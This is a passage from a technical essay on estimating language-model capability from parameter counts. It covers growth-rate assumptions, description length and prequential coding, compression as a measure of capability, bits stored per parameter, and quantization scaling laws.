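A wrong compute figure can also lead to a wrong size estimate. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov lowered his estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models from about 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion. Compute errors can distort estimates of algorithmic progress too. If public compute figures were right for one year's models and twice too high for the next year's, a true 12-fold gain in efficiency would look like a sixfold one. Kaplan's statement doesn't give a better estimate of that gain, because it sets only an upper limit on compute and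 doesn't match individual models with their totals. It is still good evidence that forecasters can't infer a Claude model's compute from its performance.

### Putting a date on the forecast

To predict capability from size, a forecaster could multiply the parameter count by a factor that grows with the release date. The choice of growth rate matters more than most differences in size. Over two years, the factor grows 116-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months, but only ninefold if it triples every year. These results differ by a factor of 13, which is more than the tenfold difference in size between a 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one.

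The rate also changes over time. Xiao and colleagues found that, on MMLU alone, the doubling time of density fell from 144 days to 95 after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates another acceleration to April 2024, when the growth rate of its capability index rose by 90%, around the time developers turned to reasoning models.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that this loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after pretraining. An effective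 parameter count based on loss would have barely changed. But if frontier models shrank in those years, as some estimates suggest, even a flat loss would be progress per parameter.

Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. Radar Digital reports that capability measures have not sped up nearly as much. A correction based on loss would therefore have been too small for predicting benchmark scores before 2026, and could be too large now.

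Parameter count is meant to let forecasters predict capability without benchmark scores, but they need scores from recent models to choose a rate and keep it up to date. Density has the same limitation for individual models, because nobody can calculate it until the model has been tested. Size is still useful for comparing models of about the same age, though the densing law implies that even a six-month gap changes the parameter count needed for a given capability by a factor of 3.3.

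With enough benchmark scores, a forecaster can leave out model size. Ho and colleagues extended their capability trend to October 2028 without using parameters or compute. When they tried the same method on data up to September 2024, it slightly underestimated capability over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. A trend line like this also can't show what would happen if growth in training compute slowed. That requires an estimate of how much capability comes from compute, such as their k, which they could calculate only because Meta had released several sizes of each Llama generation.

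## The description length of trained networks

The length of a compressed description of a network might measure what the network has learned better than a parameter count does, because the description would leave out parameters that do nothing and digits that don't matter. Researchers have found many ways to compress networks, but the resulting lengths can differ by a factor of thousands for similar networks.

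### Two ways to send a network

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured description length by imagining a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob. Both have the same pictures, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If both already have the same trained network, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. That is 0.15 bits when p is 90% and 3.3 bits when p is 10%.

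Bob doesn't start with the trained network, so the message also has to give it to him. In a two-part code, Alice sends the parameters first and then uses the network to send the labels:

two-part length = bits for the parameters + the sum of −log₂ p over all labels

Suppose Alice wants to send the labels for 10,000 pictures of cats and dogs to someone who already has the pictures. Without a network, each label takes one bit, for a total of 10,000 bits. A network with 1,000 parameters at 16 bits each takes 16,000 bits to send. If it reduces the average label to 0.15 bits, the labels take another 1,500 bits. The total is then 17,500 bits, so Alice would do better to send the labels without a network.

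In prequential coding, Alice never sends the parameters. She and Bob start with identical untrained networks and the same training program, and Bob trains his copy on the labels as they arrive. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the procedure one label at a time. Alice encodes the first label using the untrained network's prediction, both of them update their networks, she encodes the second label using the updated network, and so on. Since both copies see the same labels in the same order, they stay identical. Retraining from scratch after every label would take too long, so researchers use the blockwise version in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026). With invented costs for the same cats and dogs, it might go like this:

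| Labels | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.6 | 600 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 0.4 | 800 |
| 4,001 to 10,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 |
| All | | 3,600 |

Bob receives all the labels in 3,600 bits and can then train the final network himself. With that network from the start, he would have needed only 1,500 bits for the labels. The other 2,100 bits are an estimate of what the network learned from the labels, and are about an eighth of the size of its parameters. On a chart of loss during training, they correspond to the area between the curve and the final loss.

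Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The lengths below are in bits.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199,000 | 166,000 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32 bits per parameter | over 8.6 million | over 428 million | 92.9% |
| Two-part, with a compressed network | over 400,000 | over 14 million | 93.3% |
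| Variational | 22,200 | 89,000 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 45,300 | 93.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the plain two-part code needed over 9,000 times as many bits as the prequential code. Blier and Ollivier took the two-part figures from other papers, so the networks weren't identical, but they were almost equally accurate. The variational code, which sends parameters with limited precision, did better than the two-part codes but worked best with small networks that classified poorly.

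*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that asymptotically optimal two-part codes exist for a type of transformer. The waste comes from how people usually encode the parameters, not from two-part codes themselves, but no known practical method comes close to the optimum.

The prequential length depends on the training method as well as on the final network. Large networks often predict badly when they have seen only a few examples, and the total includes those early mistakes. The best network on CIFAR-10 beat the plain code on new labels after about 1,000 examples, but took 5,000 to make up for its poor start. Training the same basic design with standard improvements also shortened the code.

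### More bits without more capability

Image classifiers can learn random labels and reach 100% accuracy on their training images. Random labels are almost never compressible, so sending 50,000 of them for CIFAR-10 would take about 166,000 bits. Given a network that has memorised them, sending them takes almost no bits. By the same subtraction as before, the network contains about 166,000 bits of information about the labels.

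By this method, a network trained on the real labels contains at most 45,300 bits about them, yet it classifies new photographs with 93% accuracy. The network trained on random labels is no more accurate than chance on new photographs, but it contains more information because random labels have no pattern that would let it store them more briefly. A longer description can therefore mean that a network has memorised more without being better at its task.

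### Language models as compressors

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale images and recorded speech. Their method, arithmetic coding, starts with the range from 0 to 1 and narrows it with each symbol. In their example, the letter A has a probability of 45%, so the range narrows to between 0 and 0.45. The next letter, I, has a probability of 60% after A, so the range narrows to 60% of its previous width, from 0.09 to 0.36. The compressed file is a binary number that identifies the final range. Text to which the model assigns a high probability leaves a wide range, which takes few digits to identify.

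The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last three columns also count the model's parameters, at 16 bits each. Gzip and LZMA2 are general compression programs, while PNG is for images and FLAC for audio.

| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with model | Images, with model | Speech, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
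| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 | 262.2 | 224.9 |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion | 10.2 | 54.7 | 23.6 | 1,410.2 | 1,454.7 | 1,423.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 | 1,453.4 | 1,423.1 |
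| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 | 14,048.0 | 14,021.0 |

When parameters aren't counted, the largest Chinchilla model compresses all three kinds of data best, even though its training data was mostly text. The paper's abstract gives it even better figures of 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubles the size of the images and speech.

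Counting the parameters as part of the compressed size almost reverses the order of the models. The largest model adds 140 GB to the compressed size of a one-gigabyte file and comes last, while the small transformer compresses text best. Delétang and colleagues found that every test file has a best model size, which grows with the size of the file. A network with 38 million parameters takes up 76 MB, which adds 7.6 percentage points to the compression rate for a gigabyte of text but 76 points for 100 MB.

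With more text, large models would again compress best. If the rates in the table stayed the same, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla would overtake LZMA2 after about 950 GB of text and the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla after about 6.6 TB. Because the ranking with parameters counted depends heavily on the length of the test file, a forecaster shouldn't use it to rank models by capability.

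### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, left the parameters out of the compressed size, since their size becomes negligible when a model compresses enough text. They tested 31 models on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They measured compression in bits per character, because models split text into tokens differently, and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks.

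Across all three areas, average benchmark scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted the average score to within about 3.1 percentage points. On coding, two models with unusual designs, including the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral, fitted the pattern as well as the ordinary transformers did. A forecaster who compares models by how well they compress text therefore doesn't have to choose between total and active parameters.

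Compression predicts benchmark scores better when the text resembles the task. Compression of mathematics papers predicted mathematics scores much better than compression of web pages did. On the MMLU exam questions, the correlation was −0.93 with textbooks and −0.89 with web pages. Huang and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics because those models showed signs of having trained on some of the benchmark questions.

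For computer code, the relationship between compression and benchmark scores may be curved. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, tested newer models on several programming languages and on tasks such as explaining and repairing code. They first trained each model briefly in the expected answer format, because some models were returning empty answers. This reduced StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on one benchmark from 136 to one. After this training, bits per character correlated at −0.956 with the logarithm of the overall score. Xuyang and colleagues think the earlier study found a straight line because it covered only part of the curve.

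Both studies support using compression of new text to measure capability, but only for models that haven't had much training after pretraining. Huang's group excluded fine-tuned models because such models no longer predict ordinary text well. Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between compression and capability. For example, the three Claude Sonnet models had nearly equal loss but different capability scores.

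### A good compressor can be hard to compress

A network's ability to compress data depends on its predictions, while its own compressibility depends on patterns in its parameters. A network can have either property without the other. For example, a short program can reproduce an untrained network, even though that network can't compress text.

Delétang's group used a transformer with 38 million parameters to compress the Wikipedia text to 6.4% of its original size, not counting the parameters. They also ran ordinary compression programs on the parameters of a transformer of that size. Gzip reduced the file to 92.2% of its original size, and LZMA2 reduced it to 89.1%. The method designed for the 16-bit format did better on a Llama model, but it removed only about a third of the file.

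Lossless compression has to reproduce every digit of a network's parameters, including digits that barely affect the output. A description can be much shorter if it only has to preserve what the network does. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Cowley and colleagues shrank a 60-million-parameter model of the macaque visual system about 5,000-fold, with little loss of accuracy. At 16 bits per parameter, that would reduce a 120 MB file to about 0.024 MB. The genomic bottleneck experiment also preserved much of a network's ability with far fewer numbers. In both cases the researchers trained a large network to find the small one, so they couldn't have worked out the smaller size from the original design.

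### Counting the parameters that matter

Some researchers estimate how many of a network's parameters the training data has really determined. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, used a measure called effective dimensionality. It looks at how sharply the loss rises when the parameters move away from their trained values in each of several independent directions:

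effective dimensionality = the sum of λᵢ/(λᵢ + z) over all directions

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i, and z is a constant chosen in advance. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1, and a flat one adds nearly 0. With z = 1, a network with four parameters and curvatures of 100, 10, 1 and 0.01 has an effective dimensionality of 0.99 + 0.91 + 0.50 + 0.01 = 2.41.

Maddox's group trained image classifiers of increasing width. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training pictures almost perfectly, making them wider lowered their effective dimensionality and improved their predictions on new pictures. The networks with more parameters therefore had simpler solutions. Maddox and colleagues caution that the comparison works only between networks that have similarly low training loss and are parameterized the same way. Rescaling the parameters can change the curvatures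 without changing what the network does.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of adjustable values needed to train a network for a task. To measure it, researchers pick random directions in parameter space and train the network only along those directions. They add directions until the network reaches 90% of the performance it gets when every parameter can change.

Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied this to models pretrained on large amounts of text. To recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning, RoBERTa-Base needed 896 directions and the larger RoBERTa-Large needed 207. On a similar task with pairs of questions, they needed 896 and 774. The larger model probably needed fewer because it had already learned more of what the task required during pretraining.

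The 207 numbers describe only the change from the pretrained RoBERTa-Large, which has about 335 million parameters, and Bob would need that model first. For a network trained from scratch, the whole description has to fit into the chosen directions. In one such case that Blier and Ollivier cite, a small network needed 2,900 directions for CIFAR-10. At 32 bits each, this is 92,800 bits, twice the length of the best prequential code, and the network was only 70% accurate.

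### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics for models in which different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. It measures complexity with the learning coefficient, λ, which describes how the volume of parameter settings with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this volume is proportional to ε^λ.

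In a model with two parameters, if the loss rises in every direction from the best setting, the good settings form an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the second parameter has no effect, the good settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. In general, λ is half the parameter count when every parameter matters independently, and lower when some are redundant.

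A larger volume takes fewer bits to locate. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-part code exists whose extra length, compared with a code that already knows the true pattern in the data, grows as λ log n for n examples. In the older theory, λ is half the parameter count. For the 13-million-parameter network in the CIFAR-10 comparison, that would give about 100 million bits, while the prequential code needed 45,300 bits for an equally accurate network.

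Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so Urdshals's group estimated it by sampling parameter settings close to the trained ones. The group then rounded the parameters of Pythia models, a family of open language models, more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed finer rounding. Over much of training, the number of possible values each parameter needed rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98) in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

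Since λ also rose during training, these models became harder to compress as they learned. This is some of the best evidence that description length grows with capability within a single training run. The match with theory is looser than the R² suggests. The theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits per parameter, which is the logarithm of the number of values, and a number and its logarithm can look alike over a narrow range. A rise of 0.5 in loss is also large, almost 20 times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Urdshals and colleagues report similar results for other limits, though. The estimates of λ are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

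These measures aren't interchangeable. In *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, Zhou and Landsittel (2026) compared three other estimates of how many parameters small networks effectively use. The estimates were similar only when the networks fitted the data well.

### Information for an observer with limited computation

If computation is unlimited, a capable network can have a surprisingly short description. AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the training method and a random seed could reproduce its parameters, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. But running that program would take thousands of hours on specialised chips. Anyone without that much computation would need the parameters themselves, or something close to them.

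Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore put a time limit on the description. Among all programs that can run within the limit, they take the one that minimises this total:

length of the program + expected bits for the data, given the program

The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the patterns that an observer with limited computation can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. The output of a good pseudo-random generator has almost no epiplexity, because no fast program can predict it without the seed.

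Finzi's group trained language models to predict the results of three short rules, about equal in length, for updating a row of black and white cells. The first produced regular patterns that the models learned quickly, so it had little epiplexity. The second produced results that the models couldn't predict at all, and had almost none. The third mixed random-looking behaviour with recurring shapes, and the models kept learning more about it as they trained, which gave it the highest epiplexity.

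Higher epiplexity can also coincide with more useful knowledge. The team trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves before the final position, and the other listed the final position first. The second format made the games harder to predict and gave them a higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were about as good at chess puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead. But the team stresses that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the patterns a model has learned are relevant to a particular task.

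Epiplexity usually rises with the computation available, but it can also fall. For the third rule, the team compared a standard model with a looped one that could work through the steps one at a time. With little computation, the standard model did better by learning many facts about the recurring shapes. Above a certain amount of computation, the looped model had a much shorter description and made better predictions, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues think such cases are uncommon and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data.

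Epiplexity has been estimated with prequential coding and with a more rigorous method called requential coding. In requential coding, a student network trains on text generated by a teacher network, and the code length counts only the difference between their predictions, so it excludes random details of the training text. The prequential estimates were typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets in the same order. In another test, ordinary text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then images, where more than 99% of the information was random.

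### Description length in a forecast

Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network, even after training it. A forecaster can, however, estimate the prequential length in advance from a scaling law, as Finzi's group did for large collections of text, images and video. For a model trained on D tokens, the area under the loss curve and above the final loss is

description length in bits ≈ B × D^(1−β) × β/(1−β) ÷ ln 2

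With the re-fitted Chinchilla constants, B is 2085 and β is 0.366. The next table applies the formula to the two DeepMind models.

| Model | File at 16 bits | Training tokens | Estimated description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 560 GB | 300 billion | 4 GB |
| Chinchilla | 140 GB | 1.4 trillion | 11 GB |

Chinchilla has the longer estimated description and the better benchmark scores, even though its file is a quarter of the size. This is weaker support for description length than it appears, because the formula doesn't include the number of parameters. The loss due to a model's finite size is the same at every point in training, so it cancels out. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on Chinchilla's data would also get an estimate of 11 GB, although its whole file would take up only 2 GB. The file is itself a description, so that estimate must be too high.

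The mistake is possible because the method subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference isn't necessarily an upper bound. The formula also treats the final losses of separate training runs as if they came from one continuous run. It ranks models trained on similar text only by the number of tokens they were trained on, which a forecaster must already know to use the formula.

Description length probably rises with capability when developers train similar models on more data, as the Pythia results suggest. It is unreliable for comparing different kinds of networks, because random labels can lengthen the description without adding ability, and wider or looped networks can perform better with simpler solutions. For an existing language model, measuring how well it compresses new text is easier and predicts benchmark scores better. Forecasters can't run that test on a model that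 hasn't been trained yet, so they would have to predict its loss from planned parameters and training tokens, as scaling laws already do.

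## How many bits a parameter stores

The exact amount of information in a collection of web pages is unknown, so researchers measure bits per parameter by training models on synthetic data. These experiments on small transformers have produced two widely used figures, about 2 bits per parameter for facts and about 3.6 for random strings.

### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used a program to invent up to 20 million people. It gave each person a name and six random facts, then turned them into a short biography. Choosing among n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so the facts about one person contain 47.6 bits:

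| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

With 160 million possible names and a million people, each name adds about 7 bits, which brings the total to about 55 million bits.

A model could also get partial credit, based on the probability it gave to the right answer. If it gives the correct university a probability of 50%, it is one bit short of certainty, so it gets 7.23 of the 8.23 bits. The count covers only names and facts, not the stock phrases around them.

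The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters and used the GPT-2 architecture with small changes. At every dataset size, the best ones stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. When the data contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. Architectures like those of Llama and Mistral gave about the same result.

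To store 2 bits per parameter, a model had to be trained on each fact about 1,000 times, usually in different wording. With 100 exposures, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter and began to depend on the model's architecture. Llama's architecture then stored up to 1.3 times less than GPT-2's because its feed-forward layers were harder to train.

Junk data did more damage. In one test, seven-eighths of the training text described 100 million other people, each appearing too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to the useful facts, the model stored one-twentieth as much of that information as it did without the junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than it had with 100 exposures and no junk. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm.

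Putting a special token before every useful biography cut the loss in capacity from 20-fold to twofold, even without any explanation of what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar benefit by putting a site's domain name, such as wikipedia.org, before its text. A model trained on ordinary web pages may therefore store far fewer than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

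### Random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with no patterns. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string carried 704. A model can't predict a new random string better than chance, so if it predicts the training strings better than chance, it must have memorized something about them. The team calculated how many bits compressing each string with the trained model would save.

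The experiments used models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters and datasets of different sizes. The paper's abstract mentions models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the largest ones were used to test whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data. The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 strings.

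Doubling the numerical precision only slightly increased how much each parameter stored. Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and those trained with 32-bit numbers stored 3.83. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter.

When random data exceed a model's capacity, the model stores about the same total but less of each string. With ordinary text, predictions on new text got worse as the dataset grew towards the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage separately has to save space by using what passages have in common, which also helps it predict text it hasn't seen.

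Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the method on a 2.2-million-parameter model and got 3.95 bits per parameter. The result depended on training length, as the same model had reached only 3.04 after a sixteenth as many steps.

In the same study, LoRA adapters, which are small sets of new parameters trained on top of a frozen model, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. An adapter's parameter count alone doesn't determine how much it stores. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one attached to the feed-forward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one attached to attention stored 2.03. On a frozen model with random parameters, an adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's outputs were too weak to express a confident prediction. Adding one trainable number to scale the outputs raised that to 3.23.

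### Why the two figures differ

Part of the gap probably comes from what each experiment measures. A model that learns biographies also has to learn English sentences, which takes up capacity without adding to the score. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person a single biography with fixed wording, the score fell slightly, which they attribute to the model memorising sentence structures. A model trained on random strings has nothing else to learn, so the measurement includes everything it stores.

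The random-string models also trained for much longer. Each processed about 2 billion strings, so a model trained on 16,000 different strings processed each one about 128,000 times. Tan and colleagues' results show that training length can matter, but Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that more training would have raised their figure. Neither group ran both tests on the same models, so it isn't clear how much each cause contributes.

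For forecasting, 2 bits per parameter is the better guide to how many facts a well-trained model can hold, and 3.6 bits is closer to the most it can hold of any kind of information. Both are lower bounds in principle, because a better training method might store more.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the calculation is 8 × 10⁹ × bits per parameter ÷ 8 bits per byte:

| What the bits represent | Bits per parameter | Size |
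|---|---|---|
| File at 16-bit precision | 16 | 16 GB |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |

Lossless compression would still leave a file of about 11 GB, which means much of the information in that file is not stored training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of storage per token, far too little to memorise the training set. Both results are extrapolations, since 8 billion parameters is 16 times the size of the largest model in the biography tests and 400 times the size of the largest in the random-string tests.

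### Rounding a trained model

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a short list of values. Four bits allow 16 values. If those run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.237 becomes 0.2. At four bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 GB.

Rounding parameters to fewer bits, called quantization, gives a second test of the storage figures. A parameter stored in 4 bits can't hold more than 4 bits of information. If trained parameters hold 2 to 4 bits each, rounding them to 8 bits should do little harm, and rounding to 4 or fewer should be risky. Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern. Rounding to 8 bits had almost no effect, even on models already storing as much as they could, but rounding to 4 bits cut storage from 2 bits per parameter to about 0.7. Four bits are enough to hold 2 bits of facts, so the rounding method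 must have wasted space. They suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantization during training.

The damage also depends on how much text the model has read. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models, most with 30 million to 220 million parameters, and rounded them afterwards. They found that rounding to P bits adds a loss roughly proportional to

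D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P/0.59)

By this formula, each bit removed multiplies the damage by about 5.4, and ten times as much training text multiplies it by 3.2. If a developer plans to round the model heavily, training beyond a certain point makes the final product worse. At 8 bits, reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of text. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect becomes noticeable at around 5 bits. Kumar and colleagues suspect that longer training packs more information into the parameters, so rounding destroys more of it, which would fit the storage experiments.

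### Effective parameters at low precision

A model can adapt to rounding if it happens during training. Kumar and colleagues describe what remains of the penalty as a smaller effective parameter count. When only the parameters are rounded, it is

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/2.67))

and N_eff replaces N in the Chinchilla loss formula. (Their fit also includes a small offset, which this version omits.) For an 8-billion-parameter model, the formula gives:

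| Bits per parameter | Effective parameters | File size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.0 billion | 16 GB |
| 8 | 7.6 billion | 8 GB |
| 4 | 6.2 billion | 4 GB |
| 3 | 5.4 billion | 3 GB |

Low precision looks attractive if file size is the constraint. A 16 GB file holds 32 billion 4-bit parameters, which by the formula are equivalent to about 25 billion at full precision.

Saving computation during training is harder because developers also have to round the numbers that pass between layers and those that attention keeps from earlier tokens. Rounding each of these adds a similar factor to the formula and further reduces the effective parameter count. Assuming that the computation required is proportional to the number of bits, Kumar and colleagues found that 7 to 8 bits was best for any amount of training compute. Going below 4 bits would require models more than four times larger.

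Better rounding methods soon lowered the best precision for a given model size. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first mixes the values so that a few extreme ones don't stretch the scale, then discards training signals from values with large rounding errors. In models with up to 800 million parameters, 4 bits gave the best accuracy for a given model size, beating 16-bit models almost four times as large. Training was stable even at 1 bit. The effective size of a low-precision model therefore depends on the rounding method as well as the number of bits.

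The formula is also less accurate for other number formats. Kumar's group fitted it to models rounded to whole-number steps, but most developers use floating-point numbers, whose steps are finer near zero. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports large errors when a law of this type is applied to low-precision floating-point training. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) keeps the idea of an effective parameter count that levels off as bits are added, and applies it to models with about 1 bit per parameter.

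### Errors that don't shrink with scale

An effective parameter count implies that a developer can make up for low precision with a larger model. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of the penalty from low precision remains however large the model gets. Low-precision training usually keeps a precise copy of each parameter but calculates with a rounded one.

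Suppose the best value for a parameter is 0.25, but only whole numbers are available. While the rounded value is 0, training pushes the unrounded copy up towards 0.25. If the copy reaches 0.5, it rounds to 1, and training pushes it back down three times as hard. In this example, the rounded value repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 forever. Its average loss is 3/16, while staying at 0 would give 1/16.

Kim and colleagues added a fixed penalty for such errors and fitted the new law to 375 training runs with up to 910 million parameters. In tests on larger models or more text, its mean squared error was up to 11 times lower than that of the best earlier law. The law also implies that the best precision rises with training compute, because the fixed penalty matters more as the other losses shrink. If 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit, using 8 bits throughout the model is best under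 the law above about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The exact threshold is uncertain because it is about 250 times the compute of their largest run, though less than a tenth of Chinchilla's.

A much larger test gives some support to this view. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters in a 4-bit format, on up to a trillion tokens. With every layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model's training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Keeping the last 15% of layers at 16 bits prevented this, and the final losses were within 1.2% and 0.81% of those from 16-bit training. A 1.2% gap isn't trivial, because on a loss of 2 it is 0.024, about the difference the re-fitted Chinchilla formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. The ranking of methods also didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments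 could have picked the wrong method.

Ternary models are a more extreme case, because each parameter is −1, 0 or 1 and so stores at most 1.58 bits. According to a review of earlier work in *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026), models with 2 bits or fewer per parameter need more training text before they stop improving. They also do better if developers spend about 90% of the training budget at full precision before switching to low precision.

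*Linger and Lose* (2026) repeated the biography test on ternary models with 2.5 million to 50 million parameters, giving each more facts than it could hold. The smallest stored about 36% as much knowledge as its 16-bit counterpart, and the largest only 6%. At every size, the ternary models were only slightly worse at predicting text. Under a scaling law based on loss, a ternary model could therefore appear nearly equal to a 16-bit model that stores many times more facts.

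### Storage and capability

For transformers with similar designs, precision and training, the number of bits stored is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. This held across a 500-fold range of sizes in the biography tests and a 200-fold range in the random-string tests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to infer a model's size from the facts it stores.

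The relationship also extends to mixture-of-experts models if a forecaster counts total parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts, which used just 8.8% of their parameters for each token. These models stored only 1.3 times fewer bits per total parameter than dense models. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define. It also suggests, on indirect evidence, that a high total parameter count protects knowledge against quantization.

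Mixture-of-experts models usually perform worse than dense models with the same total parameter count. Allen-Zhu and Li's result suggests that a lack of storage doesn't explain this, so lower computation per token is the more likely cause.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Gopher could store 126 GB and Chinchilla only about 32 GB, yet Chinchilla did better on trivia. A model may also be unable to use information it has stored. Models trained on only one fixed biography of each invented person could complete the original sentences. But after further training on questions and answers about some of the people, they could answer almost no questions about the rest.

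Two models can also be equally good at a task while storing very different amounts of information. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition in two ways, by showing it correct answers and by rewarding it for finding them. At equal accuracy, the adapter shown the answers stored about three times as much information about its particular training examples. When the team planted two-digit secrets in the training data, the adapter shown the answers stored 92% of the secrets' bits, and the adapter trained with rewards stored none.

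## Estimating the size of closed models from what they know

If transformers store roughly the same number of bits per parameter, a forecaster can estimate a model's parameter count from how much knowledge it stores. This would be useful for closed models, which people can use but not download, because their developers almost never publish a parameter count. Until 2026, outsiders mainly estimated these models' size from their speed and price.

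### Inference economics

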